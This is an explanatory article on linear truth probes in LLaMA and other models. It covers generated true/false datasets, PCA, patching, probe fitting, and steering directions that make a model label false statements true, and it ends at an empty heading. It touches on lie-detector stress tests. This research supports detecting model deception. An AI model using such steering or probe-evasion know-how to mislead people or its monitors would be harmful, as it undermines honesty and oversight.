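Sentences that combine two statements test whether a probe can detect the truth of the whole sentence. In Marks and Tegmark's sentences with "both", each part is true with probability 1/√2, so half of the sentences are true and a probe can't score well by always giving the same answer. If each part were true half of the time, a probe that always answered "false" would be right 75% of the time.

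A probe can still do well by reading only the first part and answering "true" whenever that part is true.

| First part | Second part | Share of sentences | Whole sentence | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 50.0% | true | right |
| true | false | 20.7% | false | wrong |
| false | true | 20.7% | false | right |
| false | false | 8.6% | false | right |

Each part is true with probability 0.707 and false with probability 0.293, and the shares in the table are products of these numbers. The probe that reads only the first part is right in 50.0 + 20.7 + 8.6 = 79.3% of cases, and one that reads only the second part does equally well. A probe can therefore reach 79% accuracy on this set without access to the truth of the whole sentence. The figure is the same for the sentences with "or".

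No choice of probabilities removes this shortcut, because a false first part always makes the whole sentence false. A generator could reduce it slightly by leaving out sentences with two false parts and making a quarter of the set true-false and a quarter false-true. A probe that reads only one part would then be 75% accurate, but the parts would no longer be independent, since a false first part would guarantee a true second one. Scoring the four kinds of sentence separately is simpler. A probe that reads only the first part gets every true-false sentence wrong, and about 310 of Marks and Tegmark's 1,500 sentences should be of this kind.

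### Truth and probable text

Truth and likelihood are closely correlated in Marks and Tegmark's affirmative sets, but the correlation reverses in the negated copies. The table gives the correlation between a sentence's truth and the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it, which is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. The correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that true sentences have a higher log-probability than false ones on average.

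| Set | Affirmative sentences | Negated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 | −0.63 |
| Spanish words | 0.95 | −0.89 |

The correlation changes sign because the model is more likely to continue "The city of Paris is not in" with "France" than with any other country, although that makes the sentence false. A probe that relies on likelihood would thus do well on the affirmative sentences and worse than chance on the negated ones. In a training set with equal numbers of both, likelihood is only weakly related to truth. If the log-probabilities have the same average and spread in the two halves, the correlation over the combined set is the mean of the two correlations, about 0.11 for the cities and 0.03 for the Spanish words.

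Marks and Tegmark also built a dataset of texts that differ in likelihood, without regard to truth. They had LLaMA-13B write 10,000 texts of up to 100 tokens each, with no prompt. For the last token, they took either the model's most likely choice or its 100th most likely one. One text with a likely ending is a fragment of a market report on women's sweaters, and one with an unlikely ending is a programmer's question about getting an app to work with Python 3.7.

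A probe trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text learns a direction for likelihood. It accurately classified the Spanish sentences as true or false, as expected from the 0.95 correlation between their truth and likelihood, but did worse than chance on sets where the two are negatively correlated. A probe trained on true and false statements that succeeds on those sets must therefore rely at least partly on something other than likelihood. However, when Marks and Tegmark added the likelihood direction to a model's activations, the model's judgements of Spanish sentences shifted more than they had expected.

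The set covers only a narrow kind of likelihood. The surprising token always comes last in its texts, whereas in a city sentence a predictable full stop follows the surprising country. A model could represent "this token is unexpected" and "this sentence contained something unexpected" in different directions, and a probe trained on the 10,000 texts would learn only the first. The likelihoods also come from a model's raw predictions, without any context that would make a false statement the expected one.

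*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* includes a likelihood test that shows the model example questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers. The model then assigns a higher probability to a false answer to the next question than to a true one. This reverses the usual correlation between truth and likelihood without adding "not" to the statement, so a probe can't pass by handling negation well.

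The same study also separates truth from obedience, which can coincide with it in training data. It asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets and compares the answers "(13)" and "[11]", so that the correct number breaks the formatting instruction and the wrong one follows it. A third test gives the model a character who privately holds a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, and leaves open whether the character will voice it. Each of the eight earlier probes failed at least one of the three tests. The study's new probe, trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with an instruction, passed all three.

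## What a fixed frame does inside the model

A fixed frame removes most of the differences between sentences, and so most of the differences between their activations. The city sentences all share a topic, a grammar and a last token, so their activations at the full stop can differ only because of the city, the country, or something the model has computed from the pair. Whether the city is in the country is one of the few remaining differences, and it determines the label of an affirmative sentence. The difference between true and false sentences should therefore account for much of the remaining variation.

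### Plotting activations without the labels

Marks and Tegmark looked for this difference with principal component analysis, which they also used to plot the number comparisons. The method subtracts the set's average activation from each activation, then finds the direction along which the results have the highest variance, or average squared distance from zero. This direction is the first principal component. The second is the direction with the highest variance among those at right angles to the first. They plot each sentence as a point, with its positions along the two components as coordinates.

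The method never uses the labels, so it can't fit arbitrary ones as a linear probe can. If the true and false sentences still form separate groups in the plot, the difference between them must be one of the largest differences in the set.

A made-up example shows how the choice of sentences affects the plot. Suppose truth shifts each activation by +1 or −1 along one direction. If half of the sentences are true, truth contributes a variance of 1. Each of the other features has its own direction, and all the directions are at right angles to one another.

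| Feature | Variance with one frame | Variance with sentences from many sources |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0 | 9 |
| Sentence length | 0.1 | 4 |
| Truth | 1 | 1 |
| Country or other thing named | 0.6 | 0.6 |

When all the statements share one frame, the first principal component separates true from false, and a plot of the top two components shows two groups. When the sentences are mixed, truth is the third component, so the same plot shows a single cloud. The truth signal is equally strong in both cases, and a probe with enough labelled examples could find it in either.

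Marks and Tegmark found that true and false sentences in their sets built from fixed frames separated along the top two principal components in LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B. They gave the models each sentence on its own, without a question, examples or any other prompt to consider whether it was true. In LLaMA-2-13B, the separation was absent in the early layers and emerged quickly in the early-middle layers, or in somewhat later layers for sentences that join two statements.

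In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) drew the same kind of plot for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with and without frames. True and false city sentences began to separate at layer 8 and remained separate through layer 32. On two more varied sets, CommonClaim (statements written by GPT-3) and CounterFact (assorted facts, such as the language a person speaks), true and false sentences overlapped at every layer. Long and colleagues attribute the overlap to differences in vocabulary and syntax, which dominate the top components when sentences vary. Linear probes still separated true from false sentences on both sets to some degree, so the activations contained information that the plots didn't show.

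The overlap may have other causes besides variety. The model correctly labeled about 97% of the affirmative statements built from frames, but only about 75% of the statements in CounterFact and 76% of those in CommonClaim. Where a model doesn't know a fact, or the label is doubtful, its activations can't cleanly separate true statements from false ones, however uniform the sentences are. Long and colleagues also read the activation just before the model's answer to an instruction, so their plots may partly show the answer the model is about to give.

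A different plot by Marks and Tegmark helps to separate these explanations. They computed the components from the city sentences alone and plotted other sets on the same axes. In LLaMA-2-13B, the first component of the city set also separated true from false sentences in several other sets, including varied ones not built from a frame. True and false sentences in the varied sets therefore do differ along this direction, and a frame-built set is useful for finding it when larger differences would otherwise hide it. However, the alignment between sets held "often, but not always".

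### The same sentences in three sizes of model

The number comparisons show how the alignment can fail. Marks and Tegmark plotted the sentences with "larger" and those with "smaller" together for three models:

- In LLaMA-2-7B, the sentences formed clusters by surface features, such as whether they contained the token "eighty".
- In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false sentences separated, but the arrow from false to true for "larger" pointed the opposite way from the one for "smaller".
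- In LLaMA-2-70B, both kinds separated along the same direction.

A feature that tracks whether the first number is bigger, regardless of what the sentence claims, would produce the pattern seen in the 13B model. Association does the same with the city sentences and their negations. A probe trained only on "larger" sentences in the 13B model could therefore score very well on held-out "larger" sentences but label true "smaller" sentences false and false ones true.

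Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models represent more abstract features, as later layers within a model seem to. Their evidence on size comes from three models of one family, while the evidence on layers is broader. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Poulis and colleagues compared the directions of probes trained at different layers on simple facts about cities. The directions differed among the early layers, changed sharply in the middle layers, and were much more alike in the later ones. The direction that separates true from false statements in a generated set at an early layer may therefore have little to do with the direction that separates them at a later layer.

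### Why probes read the full stop

The plots also depend on which token the researcher reads. When Marks and Tegmark used the last word of the statement instead of the full stop, the sentences sometimes clustered by that word along the top components. For example, true and false sentences ending in "China" formed one cluster.

The reason is that the residual stream starts from the token's own vector. At the last word, the starting vectors for "China" and "Peru" differ greatly in ways unrelated to truth. At the full stop, the starting vector is the same in every sentence, so subtracting the average removes it. Any variation that remains must come from earlier tokens. A fixed frame ensures that every sentence ends with the same token, whereas with ordinary text the researcher has to add or choose one.

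The end of the input also matters most when researchers change activations. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, asked Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models to answer "Yes" or "No" to statements about cities, elements and animals. They fitted a direction at each layer and at each of the last five tokens, removed it from the activations, and counted how many correct answers changed. Directions fitted at the final token had the strongest effect, and the best layers were 60% to 75% of the way through the model. But the final token here comes just before the answer, so the result is better evidence of where a model settles on its answer than of what the full stop does.

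### Finding the signal by patching

In the Chicago and Toronto experiment, Marks and Tegmark used activation patching, swapping activations between two runs of a model. The method needs two inputs whose tokens line up, and a fixed frame makes such pairs easy to generate.

The prompt began with two solved examples, a true sentence about Tokyo and a false one about Hanoi, each followed by its label. Then came the sentence about Chicago and the words "This statement is:". The experiment had four steps:

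1. Run the model with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago" and store the activation at every token and layer.
2. Run it with "Chicago", but at one token and one layer put in the stored activation, and let the later layers continue from there.
3. Record log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE), the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers.
4. Repeat this for every combination of token and layer.

Three groups of activations had a marked effect on the answer.

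| Position | Likely content |
|---|---|
| The city's name | which city the sentence is about |
| The statement's last word and full stop | something about the statement as a whole |
| The end of the prompt | the answer itself |

The effects at the two ends are unsurprising. Replacing the activation at "Chicago" effectively gives the model the other city. The activations at the end of the prompt already contain the answer. When Marks and Tegmark converted them directly into word predictions, the top candidates were words such as "true" and "TRUE". The middle group is more informative because neither the city's name nor the answer is there. Marks and Tegmark hypothesised that these activations store whether the statement is true, and used the one from the group's latest layer for their plots and probes. In LLaMA-2-13B, that is layer 15 at the full stop.

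The experiment supports the choice of position better than it supports the hypothesis. It replaces a whole activation, which also contains everything else that depends on the city, including the association between Toronto and Canada. A model that stored only this association would react to the swap in the same way. The position may not suit every sentence. The 7B and 13B models showed the middle group for both city sentences and Spanish words, but the 70B model showed it only for city sentences.

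### Two ways to fit a direction

Patching replaces thousands of numbers at once, while a truth direction is a claim about one arrow among them. Logistic regression and the mean difference can each supply such an arrow. With μ⁺ and μ⁻ for the average true and false activations, the mean-difference probe has the direction

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻,

and it scores an activation x, after subtracting the average of the set, as p = sigmoid(θ·x).

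The two arrows differ when another feature's direction is not at right angles to the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark illustrate this with a sketch. For a numerical example, suppose that truth adds (1, 0) to the activation of a true sentence and (−1, 0) to that of a false one. A second feature, perhaps how well known the city is, adds g × (1, 1), where g varies between sentences with mean 0 and variance 1 and is unrelated to the label. Each of the activation's two numbers also contains random noise with variance 0.25.

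The values of g average to zero, so μ⁺ = (1, 0), μ⁻ = (−1, 0) and θ = (2, 0), which points exactly along the truth direction. But a classifier based on θ uses only the first number, which mixes truth with g, so it labels a true sentence with a very negative g as false. If g and the noise are normally distributed, its accuracy is about 81%.

The second number contains g but not truth, so subtracting some of it from the first cancels much of the interference. The covariance correction works out how much to subtract. It uses the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies among sentences with the same label, and how much each pair of numbers varies together:

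p = sigmoid(θᵀΣ⁻¹x), where θᵀ is θ written as a row.

In the toy model, Σ has 1.25 on its diagonal and 1 elsewhere, which gives Σ⁻¹θ ≈ (4.4, −3.6). A classifier that uses this direction subtracts 0.8 times the second number from the first and is about 93% accurate. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the same direction when the two classes are normally distributed with the same covariance and the data is unlimited.

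Logistic regression is therefore the better classifier here, but its vector no longer points along the truth direction. The following table compares the effects of adding each probe's vector to an activation. Each vector is scaled so that adding it gives the average false sentence the same probe score as the average true one.

| Arrow | Accuracy as a classifier | Change in truth | Change in the second feature |
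|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, (2, 0) | 81% | +2 | 0 |
| Corrected, (1.22, −0.98) | 93% | +2.2 | −1 |

The corrected arrow also shifts how well known the city appears, which a test of truth should leave alone.

The correction depends on the other features in the training set, which may differ in another set. Marks and Tegmark therefore use it only on held-out sentences from the dataset they trained on and use the plain θ on all others. A city set is also too small to estimate Σ fully: with about 1,200 training sentences and 5,120 numbers per activation in LLaMA-2-13B, the estimated Σ has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, make it invertible by adding a constant λ to its diagonal. A small λ gives a strong correction, and as λ grows, the direction approaches the plain mean difference.

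### Making a model call false statements true

If θ is the direction along which a model stores truth, adding it to the activations of a false statement should make the model treat the statement as true. Marks and Tegmark tested this on the Spanish words. As in the patching experiment, the prompt gave two labelled translations and then a new one, which the model had to label TRUE or FALSE. They took the directions from other sets, such as the cities, so an effect could not come from anything specific to the Spanish sentences.

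They added θ at the middle group of positions for false sentences and subtracted it there for true ones. Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) reproduced this with LLaMA-2-13B in *MURANO*, making the change at the two tokens around the final full stop, in layers 8 to 14.

The measure of success starts from the probability difference PD = P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), averaged over sentences. PD⁺ is its value for true sentences, PD⁻ its value for false ones, and an asterisk marks the value after the change. The normalized indirect effect (NIE) is the share of the original gap that the change closes:

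- false to true: NIE = (PD⁻* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻)
- true to false: NIE = (PD⁺* − PD⁺) / (PD⁻ − PD⁺)

Suppose a model has a PD of 0.70 on true sentences and −0.50 on false ones, a gap of 1.20. If adding θ raises the PD of the false sentences to 0.52, then

NIE = (0.52 + 0.50) / (0.70 + 0.50) = 1.02 / 1.20 = 0.85.

An NIE of 0 means the change had no effect, and an NIE of 1 means the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. The NIE can exceed 1 if the model labels the false statements true even more confidently.

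The table gives the results for logistic regression (LR) and the mean difference (MD).

| Training set | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | LR | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | MD | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | LR | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | MD | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
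| "Larger" | LR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| "Larger" | MD | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | LR | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | MD | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | LR | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | MD | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Bayat Makou and colleagues obtained 0.88 and 0.98 for the mean difference from cities and negations in the 13B model, close to the original 0.85 and 0.97.

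Directions learned from city sentences can thus change a model's judgements of Spanish translations almost completely. In the 13B model, the mean difference had a larger effect than logistic regression in all ten comparisons, although the two kinds of probe classified the Spanish sentences about equally well. A probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show how strongly its direction influences the model. In the 70B model the gap was smaller, and logistic regression had the larger effect in three of the ten comparisons.

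Part of the gap may come from the size of the change rather than its direction. Scaling each arrow to its own probe's scores makes the logistic regression arrow as long as θ times the cosine of the angle between them, so it is never longer than θ. In the toy model it is 78% as long as θ. At an angle of 85 degrees, which is quite possible with thousands of dimensions, it would be 9% as long, and a weak effect would not be surprising.

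Sadeghi and Becker avoided this problem by scaling each direction so that it changed the model's next-word predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. In three recent models, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly, the best classifier's direction changed the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did. The direction therefore matters as well as the size, but how much it matters varies by concept. For positive and negative reviews, the two directions had about the same effect. Neither TruthfulQA nor the review set uses frames.

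One result in the table weakens the case for training on opposites. In the 13B model, adding the "smaller" sentences to the training set lowered the effect of the mean difference from 0.71 to 0.26 in one direction and from 0.79 to 0.53 in the other, though it made the probes more accurate on the Spanish sentences. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising and do not explain it.

### The direction that had nothing to do with truth

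The last two rows of the table pose a more serious problem. The likely and unlikely texts contain no statements labelled true or false, yet their mean difference scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13B model. This nearly matches the result for the cities in the false-to-true direction and beats the paired number comparisons in both directions.

A high NIE shows that a direction influences the model's answer, but not that it represents truth, because the likelihood direction, which is not about truth, also largely passes this test. The evidence for a truth direction therefore comes from how far its NIE exceeds that of the likelihood direction. For the mean difference from cities and negations, that margin is 0.15 from false to true and 0.43 from true to false in the 13B model, and 0.13 and 0.68 in the 70B model. The evidence is thus much stronger when the model rejects true statements than when it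 accepts false ones.

Marks and Tegmark suspect that the effect comes from the test sentences, because truth and likelihood are so closely linked in the Spanish ones. If the model's answer depends partly on how likely a translation is, then making the translation look likely will push the answer towards TRUE. The negated Spanish sentences would be a harder test, because the likelier ones tend to be false. A direction should have the same effect there if it works through truth, but not necessarily if it works through likelihood.

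A random direction would be a weaker control than the likelihood direction, because the likelihood direction is an organised feature that the model uses. A random direction rules out only the possibility that any disturbance has the same effect. In a test of a different probe in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), random directions hardly changed the error rate of Qwen2-7B-Instruct, while the learned direction changed it by about nine percentage points.

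The test also measures only the words TRUE and FALSE. A direction that made the model more inclined to write TRUE, whatever the statement, would score well when added to false sentences and when subtracted from true ones. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel and colleagues instead measured the probability that LLaMA3-8B gives the right word in an ordinary sentence about which language a person speaks. The right language was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences of the same kind than after true ones. Adding the mean difference between true and false sentences at layer 11, multiplied by three, tended to raise its probability again, even after false sentences. The model wasn't answering TRUE or FALSE, so a bias towards one of those words can't explain the effect.

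### Why a model might compute truth at all

A language model is trained only to predict the next token, so it isn't obvious why it should mark a finished sentence as true or false. Ravfogel and colleagues propose that statements tend to appear near others with the same truth value. In 2,913 annotated news articles, two events from the same article were both labeled certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that detects one false statement can then adjust its predictions to make another more likely.

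They tested the idea on a model with a single layer. Each training example had four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. Either both attributes were correct, or the program drew both at random. If a share ρ of the examples is true, and there are many possible attributes, then knowing whether the first pair is true improves the prediction of the last token by

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

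The entropy of the truth label is 1 bit when half of the examples are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even at 99%, the model learned to separate true from false. It memorised the correct attributes within the first 1,000 batches of training, and after about 7,500 a linear classifier could suddenly read truth from its activations.

In a simplified version of the model, the layer adds a vector for the attribute it has memorised for the subject and subtracts a vector for the attribute it has just read. The vectors largely cancel when the two attributes match, but both remain when they differ, which makes the total longer. The model then rescales all activations to the same length, which turns the difference in length into a difference in direction that a linear probe can detect. Without this rescaling, no linear probe could separate true statements from false ones.

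The examples resemble the rows of a table, with one subject and one correct attribute each, so the mechanism fits frame-built sentences unusually well. But it detects whether the subject and attribute match, which is what association meant for the city sentences. None of the examples contains "not", so they give no reason to expect a signal that still tracks truth in negated sentences, like the one in the later layers of larger models. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the mechanism as one way a truth direction could arise, and probably not the only one. They also trained slightly larger models, with two to nine layers, on English sentences from CounterFact, and again the models memorised the facts first and separated true from false later. Each of these models saw only one kind of fact, such as where people work, and Ravfogel and colleagues left open whether a direction learned from one kind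 would work on another.

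## Carrying a probe from one generated set to another

A transfer test between generated sets may change the topic, the frame, the polarity (whether a sentence is affirmative or negated), or the amount of work needed to judge a sentence. Probes usually still work when the topic changes. Some fail on negated sentences, and nearly all fail on sentences that require counting.

### Leaving out one topic

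Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on five of their six topics and tested it on the sixth, leaving out each topic in turn. Accuracy averaged about 83% with LLaMA2-7b. When they left out cities, for example, they trained the classifier on 4,626 sentences.

This test changes little besides the topic. Nearly all the sentences are affirmative, and some topics share a kind of fact. The company sentences name the country of a firm's headquarters, and some of the invention sentences name an inventor's home country. A classifier trained without the city sentences is therefore still trained on many sentences that match names with countries. This may partly explain why the classifiers did much better on the left-out cities (92%) than on the left-out elements (69%), whose atomic numbers and symbols have no counterpart in the other topics.

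Levinstein and Herrmann got similar results with LLaMA 30b. Accuracy on a topic left out of training ranged from 69% for elements to 97% for a new set of 10,000 sentences about capitals. The capitals overlap heavily with the cities, which stayed in the training data, so the 97% doesn't reliably measure transfer to a new topic. The other figures may also be slightly high, because Levinstein and Herrmann trained ten probes for each topic and layer and kept the most accurate one.

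### From numbers to Spanish words

A harder test is to train a probe on one frame and test it on another that shares almost nothing with it. Marks and Tegmark used five training sets: the city sentences, the cities with their negations, the "larger" comparisons, the "larger" and "smaller" comparisons together, and the likely and unlikely texts. They tested each probe on all their other sets, in three sizes of LLaMA-2. Besides logistic regression and the mean difference, they tried contrast-consistent search, which takes pairs of opposite statements and, without using labels, looks for a direction along which the two statements in each pair lie far apart.

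Probes trained on both "larger" and "smaller" comparisons classified more than 95% of the Spanish sentences correctly in the 13B and 70B models, with all three training methods. The number comparisons contain no Spanish, quotation marks or facts about the world, so the probes can't have relied on topic or wording. They could still have relied on how likely the text was, since a probe trained only to tell likely text from unlikely text also does well on the Spanish set.

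Transfer improved with model size. Larger models encode more facts, but that alone doesn't imply better transfer, because a model could encode both that 61 is smaller than 74 and that "silla" means "chair" but represent the truth of the two statements along unrelated directions.

Training on opposites helped for more than one reason. Adding negated city sentences helped mostly on the negated Spanish sentences, which suggests that a probe needs negated examples in training to handle negation. But adding "smaller" comparisons to "larger" ones also helped, although hardly any test sentences compare numbers. One unexplained exception is the mean-difference probe trained on cities and their negations, which transferred poorly in the 70B model, while the one trained on both kinds of comparison did well.

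Pooling opposites may also explain why adding the "smaller" sentences made probes more accurate in the 13B model but weakened their effect on the model's answers. In that model, the arrows from false to true for "larger" and "smaller" point in roughly opposite directions. In the toy model, where the two arrows are (2, 4) and (2, −4), the pooled mean difference is (2, 0). It ranks sentences well, but its length is only 2, compared with about 4.5 for each arrow, so adding it to an activation changes the activation less. The arrows for cities and their negations already point in similar directions at the layer that Marks and Tegmark used, so pooling those sets should weaken the effect only a little. They did not test this explanation.

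### Sentences with "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann made negated copies of some of the scientific facts and company sentences, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They tested probes on each copy under two training setups. First they trained the probes on the affirmative sentences from every other topic. Then they trained them on the affirmative sentences from all topics, plus the other negated copy. The table gives accuracy in percent at three late layers of LLaMA 30b, which has 60 layers.

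| Test set | Training data | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | other affirmative topics | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| Negated facts | other affirmative topics | 37.3 | 37.3 | 40.8 |
| Negated facts | all affirmative topics and negated companies | 60.1 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
| Companies | other affirmative topics | 74.2 | 76.6 | 72.2 |
| Negated companies | other affirmative topics | 43.1 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
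| Negated companies | all affirmative topics and negated facts | 59.6 | 62.9 | 56.7 |

Levinstein and Herrmann took the poor results of the second test as further evidence against the probes. But only about 3% of the training sentences were negated, with 550 in the negated company set and 16,084 in the affirmative sets. The training data also included an affirmative version of each test sentence, usually with the opposite label, so training would have reinforced the mistakes of a probe that relied on association.

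The toy model gives a sense of how many negated sentences a probe might need. If a share q of the training sentences contains "not", the average true activation is (1, 2(1 − 2q)) and the mean-difference probe points in that direction. It ranks true negated sentences above false ones only if

1 − 4(1 − 2q) > 0, which means q > 0.375.

With 3%, the probe would still get every negated pair the wrong way round. Logistic regression could do better with fewer examples, and Levinstein and Herrmann used small neural networks, so the threshold doesn't apply directly to their experiment. The threshold still shows that adding a few negated sentences is a much weaker remedy than adding a full negated copy.

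### A truth direction and a polarity direction

Bürger and colleagues explained these failures with two directions in the activations. They gave each of six topics a negated copy: city locations, Spanish words, element symbols, animal classes, inventors' home countries, and scientific facts, the only topic without a frame. They then approximated every activation a at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B as

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P.

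Here μ is the average activation of the set that the sentence belongs to. The label τ is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and the polarity p is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true in both affirmative and negated sentences. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones.

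| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | μ + t_G + t_P | μ − t_G − t_P |
| Negated | μ + t_G − t_P | μ − t_G + t_P |

The fit chooses the t_G and t_P that minimise the total squared distance between the real activations and the approximated ones. Bürger and colleagues used equal numbers of sentences from every set so that no topic would dominate. If each set is also half true and half false, the solution needs only two averages. Let d_A be the average true activation minus the average false one for affirmative sentences, and d_N the same difference for negated sentences, each averaged over topics. Then

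t_G = (d_A + d_N) / 4 and t_P = (d_A − d_N) / 4.

In the toy model d_A is (2, 4) and d_N is (2, −4), so t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2). The fit recovers truth and association exactly, though its only information about association is the polarity of each sentence.

A mean-difference probe trained on affirmative sentences has the direction d_A, which is 2(t_G + t_P). The earlier comparison of truth with association, a² − b², now becomes

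d_A · d_N = 4(|t_G|² − |t_P|²).

The probe therefore tends to rank negated sentences the wrong way round when t_P is longer than t_G.

Bürger and colleagues tested the two directions on topics left out of the fit. The AUROC along t_G was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated sentences, while along t_P it was close to 1 for affirmative sentences and close to 0 for negated ones. To check whether two directions are enough, they took the average true and the average false activation of each set, subtracted the set's overall average, and applied principal component analysis to the results. The first two components explained more than 60% of the variance for affirmative and negated sentences together, and they lay almost exactly along t_G and t_P. Adding sentences with "and" or "or", or German translations, did not produce a third large component. The same two components explain only about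 10% of the variance in the individual activations, so they describe how truth shifts an activation but very little of its other variation.

After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the activations, a new direction could still separate true from false city sentences, but it failed on other topics. A probe trained only on cities can therefore rely on a cue that exists only for cities, even if its training data includes both affirmative and negated statements. Training on several topics makes the probe rely less on such cues.

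Their classifier, TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction), projects each activation onto t_G and onto a separate direction that distinguishes affirmative from negated sentences, then fits a logistic regression to the two resulting numbers. The second number lets the classifier use a different threshold for each polarity. The table shows the average accuracy of TTPD and three other methods, all trained on the same data, on a left-out topic and its negated copy.

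| Method | Accuracy on a left-out topic |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 94.6% ± 0.7 |
| TTPD | 93.9% ± 0.2 |
| Mean difference | 92.2% ± 0.4 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 84.8% ± 6.4 |

TTPD has no advantage over plain logistic regression here, but its accuracy varies less between training runs on frames unlike those in the training data. It classified 98% of the "larger" comparisons and 99% of the "smaller" ones correctly, varying by about one percentage point between runs. Logistic regression averaged 90% and 92%, and varied by 15 and 11 points. True and false comparisons separated along t_G but not along t_P, so the model seems to treat "smaller" neither as a negation of "larger" nor as a plain affirmative.

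Some of TTPD's errors come from the threshold. It misclassified about 200 sentences in the left-out city set, all of them false, even though t_G separated true from false sentences there with an AUROC of 1. In the inventor sets, the direction itself failed to separate the sentences. The table may be partly responsible, since different people can share an inventor's name. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore changed these sentences to begin with "The inventor".

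### The same test on nine models

Bao and colleagues argued that the failure on negated sentences is mostly due to the language model, not the probe. They trained four kinds of probe on the affirmative sentences of each of Bürger and colleagues' six topics, then tested them on the negated sentences of the same topic. A probe passed if its AUROC was above 0.5.

| Model | Topics passed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
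| Llama-2-7B, base and chat versions | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat versions | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct versions | 4 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base version | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct version | 6 |

From the chat version of Llama-2-13B onwards, the four kinds of probe, including a neural network similar to Azaria and Mitchell's, scored almost the same. This supports Bao and colleagues' view that a better probe would not have helped with the weaker models. They also tested whether a probe could produce a truth direction by itself. On a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, the probes' AUROC on animal sentences was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the trained model.

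The pass mark is low, however. A probe with an AUROC of 0.55 on a topic counts as a success, although it barely beats guessing, and an AUROC of 0.49 counts as a complete failure. Bao and colleagues also probed each model at a single layer, which they chose in the same way as Bürger and colleagues, and a different layer could have given a different count.

### Six tasks from one table of cities

Poulis and colleagues tested every layer. They also kept the facts constant by building six tasks from the same city dataset, so a probe's failure on a harder task could not be due to cities the model had never learned about. They trained a logistic regression probe for each task. The last column of the table gives the share of variance in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations that lies along the probe's direction at layer 25.

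| Task | Example or form | Variance along the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|
| One city | The city of Paris is in France. | 17.0% |
| Negated | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | 13.6% |
| Two cities joined by "and" | It is the case both that [statement 1] and [statement 2]. | 29.3% |
| Count over two | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. | 3.3% |
| Count over five | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: [five cities]. | 1.1% |
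| Two counts over six | Exactly 2 are in Germany and 1 in Greece: [six cities]. | 1.1% |

Probes for the first four tasks reached a nearly perfect AUROC in the early to middle layers when tested on their own kind of sentence. Such a score is weak evidence that a probe will transfer to other kinds. The plain city probe was already nearly perfect at layer 4, where it begins to invert on negated sentences. Researchers who chose a layer by held-out accuracy on city sentences could have picked a probe that inverts or one that does not.

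At layer 25, the plain city probe also transferred to the sentences with "and", but it failed on lists of five and six cities. Poulis and colleagues count lists of two among the successes in their main text but group them with the failures in their appendix. A model can judge a list of two without counting, by checking both cities as it would in a sentence with "and". A probe's accuracy on its own task dropped once the list had three cities, and changed little between three and five. Training on a harder task didn't help either. A probe trained on lists of two had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five.

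Poulis and colleagues conclude from the AUROC of 0.82 that the model can do the task, so an inability to count can't explain the failure of transfer. This inference is weak because they did not ask the model for answers. An AUROC of 0.82 leaves many errors, and a probe could reach it with partial information about the count. Longer lists also make longer sentences, and Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out an effect of length.

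They found the same boundary in arithmetic. Their equations, such as "37 + 15 = 52", have one, two or three operations, and the wrong answers are off by at most 10. A probe trained on one-step equations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the plain, negated and joined city sentences at layer 25. It did much worse on two-step equations and worse still on three-step equations. The number of steps thus seems to matter more than the topic, at least in these models. All four, from the Llama and Gemma families, have between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may be able to handle more steps.

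### Asking the model to judge

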